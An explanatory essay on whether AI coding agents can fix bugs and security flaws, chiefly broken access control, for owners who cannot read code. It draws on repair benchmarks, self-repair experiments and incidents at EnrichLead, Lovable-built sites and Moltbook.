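# Can AI coding tools fix bugs and security flaws that their users cannot diagnose?

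## The claim, and the steps between a flaw and its repair

An AI coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands, repeating these steps until it judges the task done. It takes instructions in ordinary language, so people who can't program can use one to build a shop or a booking system and run it for real customers. In the loosest version of this practice, called vibe coding, users describe what they want and accept the AI's code with little or no review. *When the Vibes Are Off* (Kemper, 2025) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the user can "forget that the code even exists".

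The code still has faults. Some are ordinary bugs, and others are vulnerabilities, or security flaws, which let someone make software do what its owner meant to prevent. An owner who cannot read code deals with both in much the same way, by asking the agent to fix them. A common claim is that this soon stops working unless the person instructing the agent understands the underlying problem.

The strong form of the claim is that a model cannot fix a flaw its user does not understand, and the weak form is that it is less likely to fix one. A handful of well-documented repairs for users without that understanding would refute the strong form. The weak form is about rates, so it could be true even if agents fixed nine in ten flaws for people who had no idea what was wrong.

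Kemper, a lawyer who studies technology and security, comes close to the strong form of the claim. "The only path to secure software runs through manual review," she writes, adding that prompting cannot find bugs and vulnerabilities, though she allows that this may change. In Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an engineer at a security company similarly writes that review and clear specifications from experienced developers are necessary for success but often not enough.

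In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier is more doubtful that experts will stay indispensable. His deliberately optimistic essay imagines AI tools that routinely find and patch vulnerabilities during development, leaving none that are easy to find in new code. He still partly blames today's flaws on vibe coders who do not understand security, and he is less confident that AI will be able to patch flaws than that it will be able to find them. In *AI and Secure Code Generation*, Aitel and Geer (2025) expect expertise to still be needed, but less for finding flaws and more for deciding which ones matter.

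"Understanding the problem" can mean knowing that strangers can read each other's orders or knowing which line of code to change. A shop owner can easily know the first without knowing the second.

### An order that belongs to someone else

Suppose an AI agent has built a web shop. A customer logs in and opens one of her past orders, at a URL ending in /orders/1042. She changes the number to 1043, and the shop shows her a stranger's order, with his name, home address and purchases. The server checked that she was logged in, then fetched the order without checking that it belonged to her.

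*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same example, with invoices instead of orders. The flaw is listed as CWE-639 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software weakness. It is a type of broken access control, in which a program lets people reach data or functions they have no right to.

When a "Pay" button does nothing, customers complain, and the owner can see the fault by clicking it. Nobody complains about the order page, because every honest customer asks for her own orders and gets them. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) collected 46 real flaws of this family in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, and they point out that exploiting one causes neither a crash nor an explicit error. The page would also pass any functional test, which checks that code does what its owner asked for. It would fail a security test,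 which checks that code resists a particular misuse, but somebody has to think of the misuse before anyone can write the test.

A busy, well-regarded service can have such a flaw. Duarte and colleagues recount that in November 2025, a flaw in the peer-review platform OpenReview exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 conference submissions. People who obtained the data then harassed reviewers and offered them bribes.

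### What an error message adds

An agent gathers information by working in a loop. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model chooses an action based on its memory, executes it, adds the result to its memory and repeats these steps until it submits its work. The model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, standing instructions and checks.

A model can repair many more flaws when it works in a loop. Liu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a written description of each of their 46 flaws. The model repaired 30% of them when it had to answer in one go from a few source files, and 79% when it worked inside Claude Code, a harness that let it search the whole codebase, apply patches and revise them.

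An error message typically contains the operation that failed and the place where the program stopped. A failed test adds a comparison between the expected and actual results, but neither includes the reason for the failure. For the dead "Pay" button, the reason may be a line or two from where the program stopped, and the agent can often find it by reading the code there. The order page produces no error message for the agent to start from.

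Liu and colleagues also measured how much this kind of feedback helps. Many of the single-attempt patches had failed because they contained wrong line counts or file paths, so the version-control program Git could not apply them. The researchers sent Git's error messages, which concerned the format of the patches, back to eight models. The share of patches that Git could apply rose from 62.5% to 96%, but the share that repaired the flaw rose only from 38% to 51%. Letting the models request other files from the codebase, which showed how the application handled users and permissions, brought the repair rate to 66%.

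A message can also mislead. Trail of Bits describes a developer who asked Claude for help when a plagiarism-detection program crashed. Claude blamed a complicated function and rewrote it. The crash went away, but the program now produced no output. The real cause was a pair of files whose names differed only in capitalization, which the developer's Mac treated as the same file. The engineer who had written the function worked this out in minutes, which is good evidence that familiarity with the code helps. It is weaker evidence that only an expert could have caught Claude's mistake, since anyone who ran the program could have seen that its report was empty.

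### Five steps

Repairing a flaw takes five steps: noticing that something is wrong, locating the code responsible, explaining why it goes wrong, patching it, and verifying the patch. Locating and explaining make up the diagnosis. The table shows who could do each step in the web shop if the owner cannot read code.

| Step | The user | The model | A tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Can open two accounts and try one customer's order number in the other | Can run the same experiment, given two logins | Can replay one customer's requests under another's login |
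| Locate | Can report the page's address | Can trace the address to the code behind it | Can list the addresses that the shop answers |
| Explain | Knows that orders are private | Can infer the rule from the code, sometimes wrongly | Has no built-in rule for this shop |
| Patch | Cannot | Can | Can fill in a template in simple cases |
| Verify | Can repeat the experiment with both accounts | Can write and run tests | Can rerun those tests after every change |

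Someone who searches the code before any incident can notice and locate a flaw at the same time. Static analysis, which automatically inspects source code without running it, does this badly for broken access control. Its rules are written before the application, but whether code is flawed can depend on the business. Code that leaks invoices in one business would be correct in another where invoices are shared. Duarte and colleagues ran two standard scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, on 30 real flaws, and neither found any.

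A plain agent with the model MiniMax-2.5 found 3 flaws. It was allowed 200 turns per application but used 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it declared itself finished. The same model found 19 flaws when a harness first listed every route (an address the application responds to, and the code that handles it) and then had the model examine the routes one at a time, asking what each should guarantee. The applications had a median of 220 routes, so an agent that chooses where to look misses a lot.

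Using a better model made less difference than providing the list. Claude Sonnet 5 identified 22 of the 27 flaws whose routes the harness had found, up from 19, but a gain that small could be chance variation between runs. The plain agent ran only on MiniMax-2.5, so the experiment doesn't show how much direction a frontier model needs. The harness also produced about 77 reports per application, which somebody has to sort, and a second model confirmed only about half of those it checked.

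Explaining the flaw requires knowing what the application should allow. Liu and colleagues note that this policy is rarely written down and that the source code is often its only record. The owner can help with domain expertise, the knowledge of the problem a program is meant to solve. For example, the owner knows that customers may see only their own orders and that warehouse staff must see all of them, while a model has to infer both rules. Explaining a flaw is distinct enough from patching it that researchers have tested the two separately, by giving models explanations that programmers wrote.

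Patching a flaw is often the easy part once someone has described it. Zhang and colleagues include a flaw similar to the shop's, which let any user of Lunary, a platform for AI developers, delete another organisation's projects. One agent fixed it by adding one condition to a database query, so that it deleted a project only if the project belonged to the user's own organisation.

Verifying a repair takes more than checking that it blocks a known attack. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on memory flaws in C and C++ programs. The best three blocked the one attack supplied with the task in more than 97% of cases. The figure fell to between 75% and 82% against further attacks on the same flaw, and to roughly half when the researchers also checked that the program still behaved properly on harmless input. Agents tended to patch the place where the program crashed, even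 when the cause lay elsewhere. The researchers deliberately chose flaws whose cause lay away from the crash, so the drop is probably steeper than for an average flaw.

In the web shop, a patch might protect the order page but leave the matching invoice download open, or it might lock out the warehouse. Liu and colleagues report patches that stopped the attack by blocking every user, which is why they ran a functional test alongside each security test.

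### Three ways to ask

A user who types "It's broken" reports a symptom and leaves the rest to the agent. That can be enough to get the "Pay" button fixed, because the agent can press it and see what happens. The owner of the leaking shop would never type that, because nothing looks broken.

A user can ask an agent to "make it secure" without describing a symptom, but the agent then has to search the whole shop for flaws. On that kind of task, the plain agent found 3 of 30. Asking for security still has some effect. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) had GPT-4o, now an old model, rework ten secure pieces of code ten times each. The resulting versions contained 67 vulnerabilities in total when the model was asked only to improve the code, and 38 when it was asked to look for vulnerabilities and improve security. Because the original code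 was secure, even the security request introduced vulnerabilities.

Better prompts alone seem to have limited value. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) reports that simple additions to the prompt, such as a worked example of a repair, hardly changed the repair rate, whereas agents that identified flaws more accurately repaired more of them.

The instruction "Check on the server that the order belongs to the logged-in user" gives the agent the cause and most of the patch, and it implies a test. Any shopkeeper knows that an order belongs to a customer, but specifying "on the server" takes engineering knowledge, because a check inside the web page would run in the visitor's own browser, where the visitor can bypass it. An owner without that knowledge could still write "customers must only see their own orders; log in as two different customers and try to break that". If the strong form of the claim is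 true, this request should fail, because it contains a rule and an experiment but no diagnosis.

### A simple model of the odds

The chance of a repair is the product of the chances at the five steps:

P(repair) = P(notice) × P(locate) × P(explain) × P(patch) × P(verify)

Each factor is the chance that a step succeeds, given that the earlier steps succeeded. "Repair" means a working fix that a sound check has confirmed. All the numbers in this table are invented.

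| Situation in the shop | Notice | Locate | Explain | Patch | Verify | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has seen the leak | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 2.4% |
| The same, with a perfect patcher | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 2.9% |
| The owner reports seeing a stranger's order | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 24% |
| The owner also gives the page's address and the rule | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 53% |

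Raising a factor from p to 1 multiplies the result by 1/p. Improving a patcher that already succeeds 80% of the time can therefore raise the result by a quarter at most, while perfecting a step that succeeds only 10% of the time would raise it tenfold.

Zhang and colleagues' figures follow the same pattern. Their best agent at finding flaws, built on a model from spring 2025, succeeded on 12.5% of the finding tasks and patched 90% of the flaws that someone described to it. Multiplying these rates gives about 11% for finding and patching flaws unaided. Perfect patching would have raised that to 12.5%, while a description of the flaw raised it to 90%. The comparison is rough because the finding task also required a working attack. Newer models find far more flaws.

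The steps are less separate than they appear in the formula. An owner who reports exactly what she clicked also helps to locate and explain the flaw, and provides a ready-made test. Occasionally a tool repairs a flaw without going through every step. One AI-written patch that Liu and colleagues examined, for the data platform Apache InLong, happened to close a second access-control flaw that had gone unnoticed for more than three years.

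The agent's loop also raises the chance of a good patch, because a reliable test lets the agent try again after a failure. With an 80% chance per attempt, three independent attempts would produce a good patch 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2³). Real attempts tend to repeat the same misunderstanding, so the true gain is smaller. Retrying also requires a test that detects the flaw, and the shop will not have one for the order page until somebody thinks of opening an order from the wrong account.

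## Three apps whose owners could not read the code

In three incidents from 2025 and 2026, strangers were the first to test whether an app would give them access they should not have. They were attackers in one case, employees of a rival company in another and security researchers in the third. The owners had left the code to an AI tool, so they depended on that tool, or on outsiders, to diagnose the flaws.

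The incidents can't show how often such repairs fail, because they became known when something went wrong, and successful repairs rarely make the news. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) found at least one vulnerability in 91% of 200 deployed apps, but that figure doesn't measure how often attempts to repair flaws fail.

### EnrichLead

EnrichLead supplied businesses with sales leads. Its founder, who posts as Leo, was not a programmer. He built the product with AI and promoted his method on X while customers signed up.

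In March 2025 Leo noticed that someone was looking for vulnerabilities in his app, and people soon began exploiting several. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes a post from that month that begins "Guys, I'm under attack". The writer added that he wasn't technical, so he was taking longer than usual to work out what was happening. Albergotti does not name him, but eChai Ventures' *How do I keep my vibe-coded app from getting hacked?* (2026) attributes the post to Leo.

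Indie Hackers' *Vibe coding has a security problem* describes two of the faults. The first was that EnrichLead's API keys, the secret strings that a program sends to prove it may use a service, were in code that its users could reach. The second was a paywall that visitors could easily bypass. The article explains that a weak paywall of this type sends the paid content to every visitor's browser and merely hides it from view. Such a paywall would appear to work if its owner tested it by visiting without paying.

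Hours after the article appeared, Leo shut the app down.

The attacks had alerted Leo to the faults, but they didn't show him where the faults were or why they existed. Allen's article explained much of this and gave two prompts to type into Cursor, an AI code editor. One was an instruction to move the keys to a place that only the application could read. This was sound advice, but it would not have been enough for EnrichLead, because anyone who had already copied a key could keep using it until Leo cancelled it.

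The other prompt asked for a better paywall that ran entirely in the visitor's browser. A reader called this "a terrible idea" and said that a paywall belongs on the server. Allen agreed about the server, and had written as much in the article, but thought it might be too complicated for a beginner. He called his own suggestions "very flimsy" and a way to buy time. The diagnosis behind the prompt was right, but the fix it requested was wrong, so an agent could have followed it perfectly and still left the content open to anyone with a little skill. A request simply to keep anyone who hadn't paid from getting the content, even by tampering with the page, would at least have left the agent free to put the paywall on the server.

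The app closed the same day, so nobody found out whether Leo could have repaired it with this help. The tools of March 2025 were also much weaker than today's. EnrichLead is a good example of an owner who was stuck, but it is weak evidence that he could not have fixed the app.

### Lovable and the rule on every row

Lovable, a Swedish company, makes websites from its customers' descriptions. It doesn't build the databases behind them, but in 2025 it offered an easy connection to Supabase, a company that hosts databases. On a site connected this way, a visitor's browser can send requests straight to the database, with a key that anyone can see. Supabase intends the key to be public, and it is harmless as long as the database checks which data each visitor is allowed to access.

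Row-level security is that check. A database table for the web shop would hold one order in each row. Once somebody attaches a rule to the table, the database tests each row against it on every request and returns only the rows that pass. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* gives a typical example, in which the user number stored in the row must match that of the logged-in user. Reading, adding and changing rows can each have their own rule. Without any rules, the database may give every row to anyone who asks, even if the website only displays a customer's own orders.

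On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, examined Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into websites. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) writes that he could read the site's entire user table, including about 500 email addresses, because the table had no row-level security. He reported this publicly on X. By his account, Lovable denied there was a problem, then deleted its posts and the site, which later came back with a $2 fee.

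The next day Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, ran a script over 1,645 sites from Lovable's own showcase. They found inadequate protection on 170 of them, or 10.3%. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and API keys. The script examined only home pages and never logged in, so it may have missed many problems. Lovable confirmed on 24 March that it had received their email but, Palmer writes, never responded to its content.

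On 14 April another engineer announced on X that he had broken into several of the showcased sites. Albergotti reports that he needed 47 minutes to turn up home addresses and the amounts that people owed. Palmer's side then sent Lovable a formal notice with a 45-day deadline. Lovable released a security scanner on 24 April, and on 29 May Palmer published the flaw as CVE-2025-48757. (A CVE is a numbered public record of one specific vulnerability in one product.)

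The owners of the 170 sites did not notice the problem. Palmer sent a specific diagnosis to Lovable, but he complains that Lovable did not pass it on to them. The formal notice described the protection as lax by default "unless the user requests such functionality to be enabled". This suggests that an owner who had known to ask for row-level security could have got at least some of it. The incident therefore provides little evidence about whether those owners could have repaired their sites after a warning.

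Linkable is more informative, because Palmer tested it again on 24 May. The site now kept its data at a different address, and row-level security seemed to work for people who had logged in. But people who had not logged in could still read everything. They could also add records, and Palmer added one that marked him as having paid. After two months and a correct diagnosis, the flaw was only partly fixed. According to Palmer, a Lovable employee maintained the site, so a lack of access to engineers probably does not explain the failure. The clearest failure was in verification, since one attempt to read the data without logging in would have exposed the problem.

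### A rule can exist and be wrong

Palmer objected that Lovable's new scanner checked only whether a database table had a rule, not whether the rule was right. To illustrate the difference, each line of the table below describes one way to protect the web shop's orders.

| Rule for reading orders | Does a rule exist? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Anyone can read every order |
| Anyone may read | Yes | Anyone can read every order |
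| Any logged-in customer may read | Yes | Every customer can read every order |
| Customers may read orders that carry their own number | Yes | Customers are safe, but the warehouse sees nothing |
| The same, and warehouse staff may read all orders | Yes | The shop works as intended |

A scanner that checks only whether a rule exists would accept the last four. A stricter scanner could, for example, reject any rule that lets anyone read a table of addresses, without using any information about the shop. But to tell the last three apart, it would need information about the business, which static analysis usually lacks. In *CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) similarly describes the flaw as rules that "don't match the business logic".

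Lovable soon acknowledged in *Secure Vibe Coding* (June 2025) that its scan sometimes missed incorrect database set-ups. The company had added an AI reviewer that read the entire app and suggested fixes, though it could not guarantee complete security. It had also begun to block customers from putting private API keys directly into their code, and was stopping about 1,200 keys a day. Including keys in the code was one of the mistakes in Leo's app.

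Apps with faulty access rules were still public in February 2026, when an entrepreneur, Taimur Khan, found 16 vulnerabilities in an education app hosted by Lovable. According to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, the worst was a reversed access check that blocked logged-in users and gave everyone else full access. The app, which Lovable had been featuring on its Discover page, exposed 18,697 user records.

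### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post and people mostly watch. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI’s latest Pandora’s box*, describes its creator, Schlicht, as a technologist and dates the launch to 28 January 2026. Schlicht wrote on X that he "didn't write a single line of code" and had only a vision for the technical architecture. He may well be able to read code, so he is a less clear example of this group than Leo, but he left the coding to AI.

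Three days after the launch, researchers at the security firm Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes had access to its entire database. Moltbook also used Supabase without row-level security. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the exposed data included 1.5 million keys that agents used to log in, with which anyone could have taken over any agent's account. The database also exposed 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private conversations, a few of which contained keys for other companies' services.

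Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, independently found the same flaw and offered to help Schlicht. According to O'Reilly's account in 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*, Schlicht replied that he was going to "give everything to AI" and asked O'Reilly to send whatever he had.

Wiz published a log of the repair, which took place on the night of 31 January. All times are UTC.

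| Wiz's finding | Moltbook's fix | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 22:06: outsiders can read agents' keys and email addresses | 23:29: closes the tables of agents, owners and site administrators | 83 minutes |
| No new finding in the log | 00:13: closes four more tables, including private messages | 44 minutes after the first fix |
| 00:31: outsiders can still edit posts | 00:44: blocks editing | 13 minutes |
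| 00:50: three more tables are open, one with 29,631 email addresses | 01:00: closes all remaining tables | 10 minutes |

The repair took four fixes and just under three hours from the first report. Wiz made three findings during that time, and it traces the whole exposure to one configuration setting.

An outsider's diagnosis was clearly enough for Moltbook to quickly repair whatever it covered. The last two fixes took 13 and 10 minutes. But the repairs did not go far beyond the reports. The first report named one table, and the first fix closed three but left the private messages open. After the second fix, nobody at Moltbook seems to have checked whether strangers could still change things, so Wiz had to find out by altering a live post. Moltbook had not noticed the flaws before they were reported, and after each of the first three fixes it failed to catch what was still open.

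Someone who understood row-level security might have realised that a setting missing from one table was probably missing from the others. An owner without that knowledge could have asked the AI to list every table and show what a stranger could read or change in each. That list would have done for the database what the list of routes did in Duarte and colleagues' experiment.

Wiz says the Moltbook team made the fixes with its help, but doesn't say whether an AI wrote them. If Schlicht did as he told O'Reilly, he passed reports from people who understood the flaw to a model that could patch it. That would be weak evidence against the strong form of the claim, since Schlicht may have understood the reports himself.

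### Who is responsible

Lovable's formal answer to CVE-2025-48757 is that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own app. *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), marks the flaw as disputed for this reason. The Spanish copy of the record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), still had the dispute note after an update in April 2026, next to a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

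In April 2025, however, Lovable had told its customers on X that a site built with its tool was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", while suggesting a "human security review" for sensitive data. Albergotti considers this a worse mistake than the vulnerability, because Lovable promised security and then left customers to provide it. He would accept a company that openly declined responsibility. He proposes that these platforms keep amateur apps inside a sandbox, which limits what an app can do and the damage it can cause, and that owners bear the consequences once they take an app out of it.

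Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, held toolmakers responsible for security. "We can't expect novice developers to audit low-level security configs," he told Albergotti. Masad had a commercial interest in saying so. A year later, in May 2026, the security firm Red Access reported 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with Lovable, Replit and two similar services, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), some of these tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting. Masad replied that Replit's users choose whether their apps are public and can change that with a single click.

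His two positions are partly compatible. A switch marked "public" or "private" is much easier to understand than a database rule, and anyone can check it by opening the app while logged out. But the owner has to think of checking, and Dor Zvi, Red Access's chief executive, doubts that enough people will. He told Axios that his mother builds apps with Lovable and that he doesn't expect her to think about "role-based access".

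Owners who received a warning could act on it. WIRED's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data* describes messages from users of one platform, Base44, thanking Red Access for alerting them to exposed apps, which were then secured or taken offline. Red Access supplied those messages, so they don't show how most owners respond. Also, taking an app offline, as Leo had done, stops a leak without repairing the app.

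Kemper points out that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software products to design them securely, assess their risks and supply security updates for at least five years, and that the United States has no general equivalent. She expects vibe coders who market a product to risk liability themselves, which gives them a reason to look for flaws but does not help them recognise any.

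Platforms are in a better position to provide that help, and Lovable has since taken on more of the work, though it has not changed its view of who is responsible. Lovable (2026) announced in June that it would automatically scan every app before publication, in 10 to 15 seconds, and that its agent could repair simple, low-risk problems for users who switched the feature on. It told people building alone, "You don't need to know what RLS [row-level security] policies are." The quick scan looks for missing rules and exposed data but does not check the app's code for logic flaws. A deeper scan does, in two to four minutes. Lovable recommends the deeper scan before a public launch or when an app handles sensitive data, but owners can publish without it.

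## Asking a model to correct its own code with no outside information

In each of the three incidents, an outsider supplied the diagnosis. An owner without that help can still ask the agent to review and correct its own code. Researchers call this self-repair when the model works from its own explanation of the fault. Outside information is any evidence the model did not produce by reading its own code, such as a failed test, a scanner report or a person's explanation.

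A second AI's opinion does not by itself add outside information. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a critique from another model call is another inference from much the same material, unless that call can observe something new.

The best-known experiment on self-repair gave the model one piece of outside information, a failed test, and left it to diagnose the error. Later experiments gave the model no outside information.

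### From a failed test to a repair

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, tested Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now far out of date, on short Python puzzles. Each puzzle came with a written task and a full set of tests. The procedure had four steps:

1. A model wrote a program from the task description.
2. The researchers ran the program on the tests. If it failed, they kept the error message, which was often an input with the program's output and the correct output.
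3. A model read the task, the program and the error message, and wrote a short explanation of what was wrong.
4. A model used the explanation to write a new version, which then faced the same tests.

One puzzle required a program that counts votes and names the candidate with more votes than any other. GPT-4's program named a winner only if someone had more than half the votes. In the test, Connie Froggatt should have won with 4 of the 11 votes, but the program announced a runoff. GPT-4's explanation was that the program should also accept a candidate with exactly half the votes. Froggatt didn't have half either, so a patch based on this explanation would have failed the same test.

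Someone who can't read Python could have diagnosed this fault from the error message and the election rule. It would have been enough to say that the winner needs the most votes, not a majority. Knowing the rules of the task would help less with many of the other puzzles, which were about algorithms.

### Repairing compared with starting again

A model that makes more attempts will succeed more often, even if it learns nothing from its failures. To allow for this, Olausson and colleagues compared self-repair with the same number of fresh programs, each written from the task description alone. If a model writes n programs and then attempts r repairs of each, it has written

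k = n + n × r

programs in total, so the fair comparison is with k fresh ones.

Suppose a fresh program has a 30% chance of passing and all attempts are independent. Two programs, each repaired once, give four attempts. The table uses invented numbers to show the chance that at least one of the four passes.

| Chance that a repair passes | Two programs, one repair each | Four fresh programs |
|---|---|---|
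| 20% | 1 − 0.7² × 0.8² = 69% | 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% |
| 30% | 1 − 0.7² × 0.7² = 76% | 76% |
| 40% | 1 − 0.7² × 0.6² = 82% | 76% |

Self-repair is worth the effort only if a repair is more likely to pass than a fresh program. A program plus its repair should therefore be compared with two fresh programs, which have a 51% chance of success without any repair. Compared with a single program, even the worst row of the table would look like a big improvement.

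In the real experiment, the result depended on how GPT-4's attempts were divided between new programs and repairs. On the harder set of puzzles, ten programs with one repair each solved 1.05 times as many puzzles as 20 fresh programs. Two programs with ten repairs each solved only 0.97 times as many as 22 fresh programs. If the fresh programs had solved 60 of 100 puzzles, the first arrangement would have solved 63 and the second about 58. The second is closer to what a frustrated user does when asking repeatedly for a fix to the same broken program.

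### Changing who writes the explanation

The researchers then had one model write and patch the code while a stronger one explained the failures. On the easier puzzles, 9% of Code Llama's repairs passed when it wrote its own explanations, 20% when GPT-3.5 wrote them, and 39% when GPT-4 did.

GPT-4 was the strongest model in the experiment, so people wrote explanations to replace its own. Fifteen graduate students and one professional machine-learning engineer explained 40 failing programs, two for each of 20 puzzles, with two people explaining each program. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. It also wrote two explanations of its own for each program and 25 repairs from each of those.

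| Difficulty | Puzzles | Repairs that passed with GPT-4's explanations | Repairs that passed with people's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 14 | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 3 | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3 | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 20 | 33.3% | 52.6% |

Overall, 1.58 times as many repairs passed with the human explanations as with GPT-4's. The program, the error message and the model writing the patch were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from the explanations. Much of the weakness in this experiment was therefore in diagnosis. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be obviously wrong, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. Only two of the human explanations contained code or pseudocode, so the participants weren't simply handing over the answer.

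Even with a human explanation, nearly half of the repairs failed, and 85% failed on the competition puzzles, so diagnosis was not the only problem. The human explanations were also not always better than GPT-4's. For one interview puzzle, human help raised the number of passing repairs from 2 to 36 out of 50 on one program but lowered it from 17 to 10 out of 50 on the other. The participants had seen two of GPT-4's explanations before writing their own, so they were not entirely unaided.

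These results support the weak form of the claim, at least for 2023 models, because a repair was much more likely when a person who could read the code explained the fault. They also count against the strong form, since a third of the repairs passed without any human explanation. But every puzzle had tests that had already caught the failure, and the leaking order page has no such tests.

### Newer models with the same kind of help

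*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) ran a similar procedure on seven models from 2024 and 2025, allowing up to four repair attempts per program. On the easier puzzle set that Olausson and colleagues also used, the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, eventually repaired 30% of its failures, while Gemini 2.5 Flash repaired 73%.

For four of the models, Arimbur also compared repair with writing five new programs from scratch. New programs did slightly better for the smallest model, repair did slightly better for two of the larger ones, and the two methods tied for the fourth. The gaps were at most 3.6 percentage points, or about six puzzles, and the new programs were generated with a more random setting. The results are therefore only modest evidence that repair now beats starting again, but they do suggest that it is no longer a waste of attempts for capable models.

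The type of error still mattered a lot. The models repaired about 77% of programs that failed because they used an undefined name, which the error message identifies, but only about 45% of those that ran normally and gave a wrong answer. Prompting a model to work out the root cause before patching helped the more capable models most. Over two rounds of repair, Llama 3.3 70B gained 12.2 points with this prompt and 6.7 without it, although results varied somewhat between runs.

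In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) found a different problem in very small models, which tended to copy their failed programs when they could see them. The models had up to eight retries on 378 puzzles. One with 1.5 billion parameters solved 74.9% when every retry started from scratch and 68.8% when it could see its failed program, with or without the actual test results. When the small models could see the failed program, 33% to 68% of their retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% when they started from scratch.

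*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) also reports that small models did worse after seeing their failing code again, but in that experiment, facts obtained by running the code eliminated this drop in performance. Verma found that the drop shrank as models improved, and with 7 billion parameters it was too small to distinguish from chance. It may therefore not apply to the much larger models behind commercial coding agents. Starting again is still easy to try when an agent is stuck, and the user doesn't need to diagnose the problem, only to have a way to tell whether the new version works.

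### Ten rounds of "improvement"

An owner who asks an agent to "make this better" gives it no failed test to work from. Shukla and colleagues studied this situation by having GPT-4o rework secure C and Java code. They used four kinds of instruction for ten rounds each, producing 400 new versions. In each round, the model received the previous version and a new request, but no test results or scanner reports.

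The researchers checked each version for vulnerabilities with three static analysis tools and a manual review. They found an average of 2.1 per version in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three. The paper's abstract gives a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, but the rest of the paper does not show where that number comes from.

In a follow-up study, *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o revise 24 Python and Java programs for ten rounds under each of four kinds of instruction, which made 96 chains of revisions. In 43.7% of the chains, the scanner Semgrep found more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start.

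| Instruction | Shukla and colleagues: vulnerabilities found (critical ones) | Chen and colleagues: chains that degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 (29) | 52.8% |
| Improve performance | 124 (37) | 38.2% |
| Improve the code in general | 67 (14) | 44.5% |
| Improve security | 38 (7) | 28.6% |

In the follow-up, too, asking for security helped but did not prevent new flaws. According to Shukla and colleagues, GPT-4o often replaced standard encryption functions with its own or added layers of protection that did not fit together properly. In another example, they told the model only to improve some database code. By the second round it had removed the mechanism that keeps a visitor's input separate from the database command, and by the fourth it was joining pieces of text to form commands, a well-known way to let attackers write their own.

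There are several reasons to be cautious about these figures. Neither experiment included human programmers, who also introduce flaws when they add features. Shukla and colleagues found that a 10% increase in code complexity was associated with 14.3% more vulnerabilities, so greater complexity alone may explain part of the increase. The samples are also small. The second experiment's design implies 24 chains for each instruction, so 28.6% is only about seven chains, and the percentages don't exactly match whole numbers of chains.

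Scanner counts are also unreliable. Semgrep's total in the second experiment included minor findings, so the degradation may have been less serious than it looks. Scanners also miss vulnerabilities. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) used a mathematical solver to prove that 90 AI-written programs were vulnerable, and six standard tools together missed 88 of them. They run the company that built the competing analysis tool, and their proofs mostly concerned arithmetic faults that ordinary scanners handle badly. Even so, a clean scan is weak evidence that code is secure.

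Newer models seem to do less damage. Chen and colleagues repeated the ten rounds with three of them and found degradation in 10.5% of chains for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. These figures include only critical and high-severity vulnerabilities, so a direct comparison with GPT-4o's 43.7% would exaggerate the improvement.

### When another revision does harm

Some of the degradation follows from the design of the experiments. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, give a simple formula for the effect of one more revision. Let q be the chance that the current program is correct, α the chance that a revision repairs a faulty program, and β the chance that it breaks a correct one. The expected change in q is

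(1 − q) × α − q × β

Another revision lowers the probability that a program is correct, q, if q is greater than α / (α + β). Here α is the probability that a revision repairs a faulty program, and β is the probability that it breaks a correct one. For example, if a model repairs 30% of faulty programs and breaks 10% of correct ones, the threshold is 75%. Revising a program that is 90% likely to be correct would lower that probability to 84%, because the change is 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.06.

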